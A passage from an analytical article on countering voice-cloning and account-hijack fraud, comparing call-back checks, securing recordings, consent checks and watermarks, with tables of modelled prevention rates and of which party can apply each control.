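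Replying to a hijacked account to ask "is this really you?" would not have exposed the hackers behind FaceStealer, because they would have received the question. Phoning the owner probably would have, particularly as the hackers had locked some owners out of their accounts, which those owners would have noticed.

The same simple model gives a rough comparison between ringing back and securing the recordings. Suppose ringing back stops 90% of the frauds in which the victim does it. The table shows the share of victims who would have to ring back to prevent as many frauds as securing the recordings did under the original rates.

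| People with usable public audio | Prevented by securing the recordings | Victims who would have to ring back |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 51% |
| 60% | 26% | 29% |
| 95% | 12% | 13% |

The bottom row applies to a finance department worried about a fake chief executive. A firm that makes call-backs compulsory should easily get more than 13% of its staff to comply, so requiring them is a much better use of its resources than trying to keep the executive's voice secret. The top row is closer to the position of families whose voices are mostly private. Getting half of all frightened parents to call back would be very hard, and the people who hold their children's recordings may be able to prevent as many frauds by securing those recordings, without asking parents to do anything.

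Caller checks also fail if an attacker fools just one employee, and Odido presumably had many support agents for the hacker to try. If a company can redesign its systems so that one agent's password doesn't open millions of records, it no longer depends on every agent judging every call correctly.

### Who gains from which control

No single party can use all of these controls. A recruiter can delete its recording of a candidate's interview, but has no influence over open models or how the candidate's father responds to a phone call. A bank can't remove its customers' podcasts from the internet, but it can decide what a caller must do before it transfers money.

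| Control | Who can apply it | Whom it helps most | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing recordings | Whoever holds them | People with little public audio | The voice is public, or another holder leaks it |
| Securing messages, contacts and identity documents | Whoever holds them, including the person | Nearly everyone, including public figures | The fraud needs no personal knowledge |
| Securing personal computers and accounts | Their owners and employers | People whose friends or colleagues control money or software | The fraudster never needed the account |
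| Consent checks | Hosted cloning services | People whom an unskilled user wants to imitate | The fraudster has an open model |
| Watermarks | Hosted cloning services, with platforms that look for them | People whose clones appear in public | Open models, genuine footage and most phone calls |
| Checks on callers | Banks, employers, support desks and families | People who are asked to pay or grant access, above all when the supposed caller is well known | The victim skips the check, or the fraudster controls the second channel |
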